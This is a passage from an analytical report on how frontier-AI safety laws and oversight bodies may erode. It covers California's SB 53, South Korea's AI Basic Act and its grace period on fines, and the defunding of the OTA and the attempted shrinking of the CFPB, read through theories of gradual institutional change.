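From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That would have been closer to the EU's system, in which the Commission can change the compute threshold itself. Under the final law, supporters can seek an update every year, but opponents can block it by persuading legislators not to act.

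### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a national rule want to spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). For now, the patchwork is a small problem for frontier developers. The three state laws are so similar that they already form a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Supporters can reply that other states may write very different laws.

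A stronger argument is that the federal government can do more than a state. Trahan's office says the June draft would apply the leading state rules nationwide and let the Commerce Secretary set minimum standards for auditors (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). Federal officials can also consult the security agencies about threats that a state office may not know about. Cimino adds that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that some members of Congress have deep reservations about a safety law that does not also limit regulation.

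A single national rule is easier to leave out of date than a set of state laws. If only Congress could act, opponents would need to block an update in just one place. While the states can legislate, opponents have to block stricter rules in every legislature. Illinois, for example, added audits even though Congress had passed nothing.

A federal floor would keep that advantage while extending basic protection to the whole country, but it can be hard to decide which state laws count as more protective. A state might require faster incident reports than federal law does but no audits, and a company could argue that federal law overrides the entire state law. Unless Congress told courts to compare the laws duty by duty, a judge might have to decide whether faster reports protect people more than audits do.

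## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its safety institute

South Korea has no states with AI laws of their own, so its safety rules depend on one legislature and on the ministry that enforces them. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act leaves much of the detail to officials, so discretion appears high, but the vetoes are weaker than its status as a national statute suggests. If the vetoes were strong, Mahoney and Thelen's table would predict drift, and Hacker's would predict conversion. The government's main decision about enforcement, a grace period on fines, could count as either drift or conversion.

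### Duties for large models and the penalties behind them

The Act regulates "high-impact" uses of AI, the safety of very large models, and transparency about AI-generated content (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). High-impact uses include nuclear safety, medical devices, hiring and loans. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act bans no particular use of AI (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

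Under Article 32, developers of large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to handle safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister (Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*). Officials called these legal duties a world first, but they are first only among countries. The EU's duties for the most capable models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before Korea's.

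The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry cannot impose it just because a developer neglected its safety duties. The minister must first investigate and order the company to correct or stop the violation. Only a company that disobeys the order can be fined, according to DLA Piper. Obeying an order to stop could cost a developer far more than the fine.

### What the Act leaves to officials

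Much of the technical detail is in decrees and notices, which are easier to change than the Act.

| Text | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | Safety duties, the institute's legal basis, powers to investigate, maximum fines | Assembly and president |
| Presidential decree | Compute threshold, further high-impact uses, how the institute is run | President and cabinet |
| Ministerial notice | Further criteria for large models, details of risk management and reporting | Science minister |
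| Enforcement policy | The grace period | Science minister |

The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry said in September 2025 that no model in Korea or abroad had reached this threshold, but that it expected some to do so soon. The duty therefore applied to few developers when it took effect.

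Computing power is also only one of three conditions. A model must use cutting-edge technology and pose enough risk to significantly affect people's safety and basic rights. The draft decree left further criteria to a ministerial notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. A minister might therefore be able to exempt a model trained with ten times the threshold amount of computing power by judging its risks too small.

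The government can lower the threshold without the Assembly's approval, which gives it a defence against drift that California lacks. But lowering it would not help much if the minister read the other two conditions narrowly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, wants to drop the threshold and have the safety institute test models after their release instead. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argues that computing power predicts risk poorly, partly because fine-tuning can make a model much more powerful at little extra cost.

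That would catch some dangerous models below the threshold, but only once people were already using them. Keeping the threshold and adding the tests would cover both cases.

### How strong the veto is when one party governs

When the Assembly passed the Act, the president's party held a minority of seats. Repeal would have required either agreement between the opposition and the president or a two-thirds vote of the Assembly to override a presidential veto. Since Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, his Democratic Party has held both the presidency and a majority in the single-chamber Assembly. The opposition can now delay a bill in committee or with a filibuster but cannot block it indefinitely.

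| | Under a divided government | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | Assembly majority and a president from another party, or two-thirds of the Assembly | Governing party |
| To apply it differently | President or science minister | President or science minister |
| To withdraw the money | Government and Assembly, in the annual budget | Governing party |
| Veto strength | Strong against a rewrite, weak against a new interpretation | Weak against a united majority, strong against a minister who wants to rewrite the Act alone |
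| Discretion | High | High |
| Mahoney and Thelen predict | Drift, if defenders can also restrain the ministry | Conversion |
| Hacker predicts | Conversion | Formal revision |

A coder should use the second column for 2026 because Lee took office before the Act came into force. On that coding, South Korea is more like Britain than the United States, even though it elects its president separately. The next Assembly election, in April 2028, could divide the government again.

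The Act has support in both main parties. It merged 19 bills, five from the ruling party of the time, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024). This support makes repeal unlikely, but it doesn't give the opposition a veto.

### Amendments in both directions

The Assembly passed amendments to the Act at the end of December 2025, more than three weeks before the Act took effect. They included support for AI research institutes, for start-ups, and for purchases of AI products by public bodies (Digital Today). The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) shows three inserted articles, all on promoting the industry, and still lists the articles on the safety institute and large models. Newspim (2026) reported that another amendment, on sharing AI training data built with public money, passed in October.

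Hacker's table predicted formal revision, and the governing party has revised the Act easily. But the revisions fit layering better, because they added provisions to promote AI without removing the safety duties. So far there is no sign that the revisions have weakened those duties.

안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. Some lawmakers want stricter rules. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Other bills would loosen the rules, for example by ending the duty to label images in which AI only corrected the colours.

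All nine bills were still at an early stage in August. If the stricter ones fail in committee while the looser ones pass, that would be better evidence of erosion than any single amendment. The need for updates was already apparent in January, when academics and companies warned that the drafters had not anticipated "physical AI", such as robots (Financial News, 2026).

### What the grace period suspends

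In November 2025, the science ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for fines (Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Some respondents wanted it to suspend the duties as well. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement. Companies have therefore had to obey the Act since January 2026, although they are unlikely to be fined for breaking it during this period.

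The ministry is also deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. For large models, this matters more than the pause on fines, because the ministry must find a violation before it can order a developer to correct it. Without investigations, it cannot begin to enforce the safety duties. Article 32 is meant to make developers find dangers before they cause harm, but the exception allows investigations only after serious harm has occurred.

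Mahoney and Thelen would call this drift, but under Galvin and Hacker's narrower definition it looks more like conversion, since the ministry deliberately told its investigators to wait. Supporters of either table could therefore count a permanent grace period as evidence for their table. A fairer test would use "drift" only for a ministry that resumes enforcement but never hires enough investigators, and "conversion" only for one that keeps choosing not to investigate.

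### The institute inside a research organisation

South Korea's AI Safety Institute is older than the Act. In May 2024 the science minister announced plans to open it at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, an existing government-funded body (Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024)). It opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly voted on the Act, with Kim Myuhng-joo as its first head (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024)).

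Article 12 gave the institute the kind of legal basis the US centre still lacks. The institute's functions are to analyse risks, develop standards and methods for evaluating safety, and cooperate with other countries. It could probably stop testing models for a year and still perform all of these. ITIF recommended amending the article to authorise the institute to test released models and publish the findings, which suggests that the current wording does not clearly provide for either.

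The government's draft decree also includes rules on designating and running the institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*. A later government could therefore probably reorganise the institute without amending the Act.

The AI Safety Institute's website lists three offices, for policy and external cooperation, evaluation, and research. The institute also promises to "actively support domestic AI companies" in becoming competitive and expanding abroad. A director could use this promise to move staff from testing dangerous abilities to helping Korean companies pass foreign safety tests. That would be conversion, and it would be hard to challenge because the Act's own purpose clause combines human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the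 Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

Japan made fewer binding commitments than Korea. Its institute, like Korea's, belongs to an existing agency, and its AI law of June 2025 has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a strategy headquarters, but none on penalties (Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025)). During Korea's grace period, a developer has little reason to fear a fine in either country. But the Korean minister can start enforcing the Act by ending the grace period, while Japan would first have to pass penalties into law.

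### Neglect or preparation

The grace period may be ordinary preparation for a new law. Companies have struggled to understand the Act. By September, the Act's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In a survey of 101 start-ups presented at the Assembly in January, only 2% had a plan for complying and were preparing to carry it out, according to Electronic Times (2026). The EU also waited a year after its duties for general-purpose models took effect before enforcing them.

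The government is still drawing attention to the Act. In November, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the president's AI strategy committee, said ministries should follow a common direction based on the Act when they write their own AI laws, Electronic Times reported. Ha said this would make the rules predictable for companies and reassure the public.

Critics see the delay as part of a wider retreat. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government used the decree to postpone the Act's consequences and narrow its reach. It also describes the renaming of the National AI Committee as the National AI Strategy Committee as a shift from oversight to growth. The committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve strategy areas. One is regulatory reform, but none has safety in its title. This is weak evidence of erosion, because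 promoting the industry was one of the Act's aims from the beginning.

Pressure from business is a better reason to worry. In October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the Act and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers (Busan Ilbo, 2026). Exempting office software would do little harm, but a broad exemption for internal use could also cover a developer's most dangerous unreleased models. Incidents in 2026 exposed this gap in the EU's law.

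In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond its planned end in January 2027. It argued that the ministry had not yet finalised its notice on the duties of companies with high-impact AI. The EU initially refused to postpone its high-risk rules, but did so months later for a similar reason.

Preparation is still the more convincing explanation for labels and high-impact uses, but it is much less convincing for large models. Start-ups without legal departments will not train models with 10²⁶ operations, and the few companies that train at that scale already prepare similar safety documents for the EU and California. The ministry could enforce Article 32 in January 2027 while giving other companies more time.

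### Evidence to look for by 2028

| Date | Would suggest preparation | Would suggest neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The grace period ends, or continues until a fixed date only where standards are unfinished | The ministry extends it for every duty with no final date |
| End of 2027 | The ministry has finished its notices and reviewed safety reports from large developers | The notices are still provisional, or the ministry has not asked for the reports |
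| End of 2028 | The ministry has investigated suspected violations, including some that caused no serious harm | Credible reports of violations have led to no investigations |

The number of fines would be a poor measure of enforcement, because it would be zero both for a ministry that corrected every violation by order and for one that never looked for violations. Outsiders could tell the difference if the ministry published how many developers submitted safety reports, how many reports it sent back and how many investigations it opened.

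The institute needs a separate test, because it could decline even if the ministry enforced the Act well. Regular evaluations of named models, including Korean ones, would suggest it was still doing safety work. If it mostly helped Korean companies win foreign customers, that would support Hacker's original prediction of conversion, although the coding for a united government points to formal revision.

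## Two older US agencies: the Office of Technology Assessment and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US testing centre still has no statute of its own, so this section uses two older American agencies to examine what opponents do when repeal is difficult. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but left the act that created it on the books. Congress later gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other financial firms, a statute meant to keep it from being defunded in the same way. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to shrink the bureau to a fraction of its size.

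### A technology office with a law and no money

Congress created OTA in the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 because members wanted advice on technology that did not come from the president's experts. The office opened in 1974 and produced about 750 reports. The act required it to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology, which put few limits on the choice of subjects and methods.

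A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director, so neither party could redirect its work alone. This makes OTA one of the few bodies whose defenders could block both changes to its rules and new interpretations of them. Because OTA also had high discretion, Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts drift, while Hacker's predicts conversion.

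Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and Congress's own budget was an easy place to start. Some Republicans also thought the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was wasteful and hostile to their party. OTA had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, so closing it saved little, but few voters would miss it.

Some Republicans still supported the office. In June 1995 the House voted 228 to 201 for an amendment by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to keep its work going on a smaller budget. In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against restoring the money, and the negotiators who combined the two bills left it out. OTA closed on 29 September. President Bill Clinton vetoed the spending bill a few days later, but only because Congress had funded itself before most of the government. He signed a nearly identical bill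 in November.

The board could do nothing about this. It controlled what the office studied but had no special say over whether the office was funded.

### Why annual funding reverses the veto

OTA's defenders could block repeal of the 1972 act with the support of the House, the Senate or the president alone. But appropriations lapse, so the agency's funding needed the approval of all three every year, and opponents could end that funding by getting one chamber to refuse once.

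Even a small yearly risk adds up. If an office has a chance *p* of losing its funding each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that risk were 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the office would have a 32% chance of surviving 22 annual budgets, the number OTA received.

A refusal to fund an office also tends to last, because a stopgap bill that extends the previous year's funding provides nothing if that funding was zero. Supporters then need a new majority in both chambers and the president's signature to restore it. Meanwhile, the staff find other jobs and the office's habits and contacts disappear.

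Rush Holt, a physicist and New Jersey Democrat, tried repeatedly to restore the Office of Technology Assessment's funding before leaving Congress in 2015. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment from Mark Takano, a California Democrat, that would have provided $2.5 million. The next year, with Democrats in the majority, a House committee approved $6 million, but the final spending law included none of it.

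By then Congress could get technology assessments from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had started doing them in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The GAO thus continued some of OTA's work, which also weakened the case for reviving the office.

Most agencies get their money every year, usually because they have clients who would complain or because their budget is part of a package nobody wants to reopen. OTA's only client was Congress. A small testing centre that publishes little and serves no organised group would be in a similar position, even if a statute named it.

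### What the Dodd-Frank Act protected

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The act gave it many powers that seven federal agencies had shared, and its duties include enforcing consumer finance law, handling complaints and watching markets for risks, according to GAO. The drafters expected the financial industry to fight the bureau and gave it three protections that OTA had mostly lacked.

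| Protection | Wording in the act | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | The Fed "shall transfer" what the director finds "reasonably necessary" from its "combined earnings", up to a cap | The Supreme Court upheld it in 2024; Congress nearly halved the cap in 2025 |
| A director with a five-year term | The president may remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal in 2020 |
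| Mandatory duties | The director "shall establish" named offices and a unit for complaints | A judge has enforced some of them since March 2025, with no final ruling |

The CFPB first lost its director's job protection. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give one person so much executive power and also shield that person from dismissal. The bureau kept its other powers. President Biden benefited from the ruling in January 2021, when Trump's director resigned at Biden's request. Four years later, Trump used it to dismiss Biden's director.

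The bureau's funding has lasted better. In the 2025 tax bill, Senate Republicans tried to cut the cap on it from 12% of the Fed's operating expenses to zero. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this did not qualify for the budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule. A smaller cut, to 6.5%, did qualify and took effect. A simple majority could therefore lower the cap, even though the bureau's funding does not depend on the yearly budget.

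The administration then argued that the bureau could not ask for any money, because the Justice Department read "combined earnings" to mean profit and the Fed had been paying out more than it earned. According to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*, critics, including former Fed officials, replied that Congress had not meant the bureau's work to depend on the Fed's profits.

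Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington rejected the argument in December 2025, noting that the bureau had always requested its money even when the Fed was operating at a loss (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Admin Must Seek CFPB Funds From Fed, Judge Rules*). She called the claim a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (quoted in Mealey's *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted*, 2026). The bureau then received $145 million for the first quarter of 2026, but its acting director asked for only $75.8 million for the second (Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*). The ruling required the bureau to request money but did not guarantee that its head would request enough.

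### The attempt to close most of the bureau

In February 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, briefly the bureau's acting director, ordered its staff to stop work. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over within days and kept the order in place. He also cancelled contracts and moved to lay off most of the roughly 1,700 employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Gets Nod to Fire Most CFPB Workers as Court Lifts Hold*. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents most of the bureau's employees, sued along with civil rights and consumer groups.

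On 28 March Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects the plaintiffs until a court decides the case. She barred mass layoffs and told the bureau to keep its complaint service running. Two weeks later an appeals court relaxed the order, allowing the bureau to dismiss employees if it found, after a "particularized assessment", that it did not need them for its statutory duties.

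Within a week, managers sent layoff notices to more than 1,500 people, about 88% of the staff (Washington Examiner's *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations*). That would have left about 200 to do everything Congress required. Jackson stopped these layoffs too. She did not believe anyone had made a particularized assessment, and wrote that there was reason to think officials were "thumbing their nose" at both courts (WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*).

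*Federal Court Vacates Preliminary Injunction, Allowing CFPB to Proceed with Layoffs* (Moran and Feighery, 2025) describes how three appeal judges overturned the injunction by two votes to one in August 2025. The majority held that employees who lose their jobs must use the complaints process in the Civil Service Reform Act, and that the other plaintiffs had not challenged a final decision that a court could review. The ruling left the plaintiffs unable to enforce the bureau's duties through this lawsuit, though it did not release the bureau from them.

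The layoffs still did not happen, because the panel delayed its ruling from taking effect to let the plaintiffs seek a rehearing. In December the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and cancelled the panel's judgment, leaving the limits on layoffs in force (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit grants rehearing en banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025)). At the February 2026 hearing, Judge Patricia Millett objected that the government wanted to give the civil service law "tentacles" that would stop courts from preserving offices Congress had created, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Shutdown Hearing Probes Courts' Sway Over Trump-Era Firings*.

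The next plan, in March 2026, was smaller and would have cut the staff from 1,174 to 556, or by 53%, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). Others put the cut at two-thirds because they count from the larger workforce of early 2025. On 19 June the full court refused to let the bureau carry out the plan immediately and asked Jackson to consider whether to change her injunction (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the injunction had been correct.

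In July the two sides jointly asked for a pause so that Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could review the plan. Jackson agreed to wait until 60 days after Johnson's confirmation, or until 3 January 2027 if the Senate had not confirmed him by then, Banking Dive reported. The chief financial officer also told her that the bureau could afford its current staff "indefinitely". That spring, the administration had warned that money could run short as early as October without layoffs.

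Johnson told senators at his hearing that he did not intend to eliminate the bureau, calling it "a creature of statute" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved him on a party-line vote in September (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026), but the full Senate had not confirmed him by early December. Mark Paoletta, formerly Vought's chief legal officer, has run the bureau since August. Vought was to stay on as a senior adviser until Johnson took office (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Paoletta becomes CFPB acting director*, 2026).

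### The wording that held and the work that stopped

The most effective wording in court was also the most concrete. Dodd-Frank requires a unit whose functions include setting up "a single, toll-free telephone number, a website, and a database" for complaints. Jackson cited that provision in her March 2025 order and told the bureau to keep all three running, and anyone can check whether the phone line works. The act also says the director "shall establish" offices for fair lending, financial education, military families and older Americans, so the plaintiffs could point to a list of functions that a staff of 200 could hardly perform.

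Other duties are much looser. The bureau must examine many non-bank lenders "on a periodic basis", with no stated interval. It "may" take action against unfair practices, but the act sets no minimum number of cases. So the bureau could comply with most of the injunction while doing very little of the examination and enforcement that had made it matter to financial firms.

GAO measured the result in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report of 1 December 2026. Under its new priorities, the bureau had closed 83% of its examinations in progress and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. Almost 40% of the staff retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026, which an injunction against layoffs cannot prevent.

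The bureau cut back even its complaint service, saying it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what had happened to them (Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*). The statute requires the bureau to collect and answer complaints, but not to publish those accounts.

The administration does not regard this as erosion. In *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (Vought, 2026), the acting director told senators he had found an agency "weaponized, out-of-control" and operating far beyond its mandate. The bureau also argues that states can supervise many firms. That division of work would be reasonable if the states were ready for it, but GAO found that the bureau had not said which firms it would leave to them and had withdrawn from joint examinations and enforcement with states. The bureau also declined to answer GAO's questions about trends in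 its supervision. The loss looks large by the standard of the 2010 act, which was meant to put federal supervision in one place.

The courts have preserved enough of the bureau that a later director could restart examinations without going to Congress. It still has about 1,100 employees, its legal powers and a source of money.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the removal of agency heads

After the bureau's director lost protection from removal in 2020, Congress could still have put the bureau under a multi-member commission. The Supreme Court had allowed such commissions since *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which upheld limits on removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's statute gives its five commissioners seven-year terms, allows no more than three from one party, and has the same three grounds for removal as Dodd-Frank.

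In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of those grounds. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to control the people who use it (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)).

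The decision lets a president remove the heads of many other agencies at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The main exception is the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court preserved the independence of the Fed's leaders because of its unique role in monetary policy, as Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor but preserves the Fed's independence* explains. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow because it ruled on the administration's failure to give the Fed official, Lisa Cook, a chance to answer the charges against her.

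Supporters of the *Slaughter* ruling think it makes agencies more accountable, since voters can punish a president for what an agency does but cannot vote out a commissioner. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling would disrupt agencies Congress had designed to rely on technical knowledge and nonpartisan expertise. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language on removing subordinates was "extraordinarily broad".

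In this theory's terms, the ruling removes one of the few ways to write a veto over interpretation into an American statute. A protected director could refuse an order to drop a line of work, but the president can now replace anyone who refuses. A rule that seats must go to both parties offers little protection if the president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Most new American agencies will therefore be well protected against changes to their statutes but poorly protected against new interpretations of them, unless their duties are precise and somebody can sue.

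A clause protecting the head of the US testing centre from dismissal would probably fail too, because the centre belongs to the Commerce Department and its director is plainly a subordinate of the president. Defenders of the clause could still argue that a body which only tests models and gives advice exercises no executive power. Congress could avoid the problem by putting a testing body in the legislative branch, as it did with OTA, but that body could not enforce any law and would depend on the same annual spending bill that ended OTA.

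### Where an idle agency belongs in the tables

The coding below uses OTA's position at the start of 1995 and the bureau's at the start of 2025, before the attempts to close them.

| | OTA | The bureau's complaint unit and named offices | The bureau's examinations and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the rule | House, 60 senators and president | House, 60 senators and president | House, 60 senators and president |
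| To apply it differently | Board with equal numbers from each party | Director, but others may be able to sue | Director, whom the president can dismiss |
| To withdraw the money | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it | House, Senate and president, with 51 senators enough for some cuts | House, Senate and president, with 51 senators enough for some cuts |
| Veto strength | Strong | Strong | Strong against a rewrite, weak against a new interpretation |
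| Discretion | High | Low | High |
| Mahoney and Thelen predict | Drift | Layering | No single prediction |
| Hacker predicts | Conversion | Drift | Conversion |
| Outcome | No money or staff; act unchanged | Mostly continuing under a court order | Mostly stopped |

OTA's end fits none of the four modes well. It was not displacement, because the 1972 act stayed in place, or conversion, because nobody gave the office a new use. It was not drift either, because technology assessment was as useful the day after OTA closed as the day before. Calling it layering would stretch the term. Congress did pass a new spending law that changed the effect of the old act, but it did so by withholding money rather than adding something.

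Hacker's formal revision comes closest to describing OTA's end, because it includes elimination and a majority openly voted to end the office. His table predicts formal revision only if a coder scores OTA by its weakest protection, the annual budget, and treats the political system as open to change. A coder could have reached that score in 1994 by asking who could withdraw the money. With the same scoring, Mahoney and Thelen's table would wrongly predict conversion.

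The bureau's enforcement record partly fits Hacker's prediction. As he expected, opponents who could not get repeal through the Senate worked from inside. But the bureau started only one case in well over a year, which hardly amounts to a new purpose. Like South Korea's grace period, this slack enforcement counts as drift under Mahoney and Thelen's definition but not under Galvin and Hacker's narrower one.

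The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint unit fits neither prediction. Layering would require a new programme to draw away the unit's work, and none has. The changes so far are decisions by the bureau's leaders, which rules out drift in the narrower sense. The better explanation is that the wording was precise enough for a judge to enforce and a union had the money and motive to sue.

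Both tables describe what happens to an institution's rules, so they don't show when an agency has stopped working but its rules are intact. A coder also needs to record the agency's output, such as examinations completed or reports published, and how it could start again. The two agencies differ most in how they could restart. A new president could order the bureau back to work on the first day in office, using the same removal power that helped to stop it. OTA has been idle since 1995 and can restart only if Congress restores its funding.

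## How the two predictors have done in larger studies

OTA and the CFPB show how opponents can stop an agency whose statute they cannot repeal, but two cases are too few to tell how often that happens. In larger studies, bodies with stronger legal protection tend to last longer, which supports part of the theory fairly well. None of these studies directly tests whether veto strength and discretion predict what form change will take.

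### Ten years of articles that used the theory

In *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann (2017) reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical articles that applied the theory between 2005 and 2015. They followed PRISMA, a protocol from medical research that requires reviewers to record how they searched and why they excluded articles. They found considerable quantitative support for long-standing criticisms that the theory's concepts were unclear, that its picture of the people behind change was too static, and that it explained little.

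It also found a problem the critics had not raised, which was that scholars who ran into the theory's limits often stretched its concepts or invented new ones, further weakening its analytical power. Similarly, *Institutional Layering* (Van der Heijden, 2011) traced the word "layering" through 60 years of research and found that its meaning had changed incrementally.

The AI cases are hard to classify in the same ways. South Korea's grace period fits two of the theory's labels. Governor Hochul signed New York's AI safety law but had it weakened, so it is hard to call her either a defender or an opponent.

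The theory's users are partly to blame for the loose concepts. Part of this literature also predates the Mahoney–Thelen table of 2010, so the review is not a test of the table's predictions. But loose concepts are still a serious problem for prediction, because nobody can count a forecast's successes and failures if each article means something different by "drift".

The literature is also a poor guide to how often institutions stay the same. Capoccia points out that scholars focus on reformers and mostly ask how they got their way. Researchers who choose cases because something changed will rarely come across an institution that has weak vetoes and loose rules but has not been converted. The British AI Security Institute is such a case so far.

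### Timing and entrenched categories

Capoccia mainly objects that veto strength and discretion "capture only incompletely" what drives gradual change. Both describe the options of powerful people who set out to change an institution, but change can also come from below, when people stop complying with a rule or the social groups that supported it shift their allegiance. Capoccia adds one feature of institutions that can counter each of these pressures.

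People who control the timing of reform can defeat a new coalition. When a scandal makes the public demand new rules that they cannot refuse, they can promise reform, refer it to a committee and wait until most people have lost interest. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the government called for less protection for large shareholders while the press was paying attention. Negotiations with managers' associations took two years and ended in a compromise close to what the managers wanted. By then the press had stopped paying attention, and lobbying kept even the compromise from becoming law.

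Entrenched categories can discourage people from ignoring or reinterpreting a rule. When several connected laws sort people or actions in the same way, the public gets used to the distinction, and judges and officials risk their reputations if they abandon it. Capoccia's example is West Germany after 1949, where the constitution, statutes and court rulings all separated legitimate politics from attacks on the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The distinction survived bitter arguments in the 1970s over the political vetting of civil servants, and a failed attempt, begun in 2001, to ban a far-right party. In that case, the court objected that the government had filled the party's leadership with informers.

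Mahoney and Thelen can answer part of this. Their account traces what each group wants, which groups are likely to ally, and which mode of change is likely to follow. On that view, a shift in coalitions is one of the ways the two conditions produce change, rather than a missing cause. Control over timing also looks a lot like a veto, since somebody who can delay a reform until its supporters give up has blocked it. But Capoccia argues that an institution can itself help to break up the coalition against it, and the 2010 table doesn't include that effect.

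The simplest fix is for the coding of veto strength to also record who can delay a change and for how long. In Britain, ministers can, and they have yet to pass the AI law they promised in 2024. In South Korea, the science minister decides when fines begin. The power to delay helps people who would rather not regulate, because the status quo is no AI law in Britain and an unenforced one in South Korea.

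Categories are harder to fit into the existing conditions, because a statute can define "safety" precisely while every related law uses the word differently. Capoccia argues that consistency is at least easier to measure than discretion, and describes an index that gives a country one point for each of nine areas of law, such as the census, marriage and education, that uses ethnic categories. A similar index for AI could count how many of a country's laws and agencies use the same definition of catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois would probably score well because they copied from one another. The US federal government would not, because it has changed the name of its testing centre twice and its term for AI once.

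Capoccia offers the German and Dutch cases as illustrations, and neither is a test of how much the two additions improve predictions.

### How long agencies last

Statistical studies of agencies avoid some of these problems because they include bodies that survived as well as those that ended. Most use a Cox model, which estimates how much a trait raises or lowers an agency's hazard, the risk that it ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

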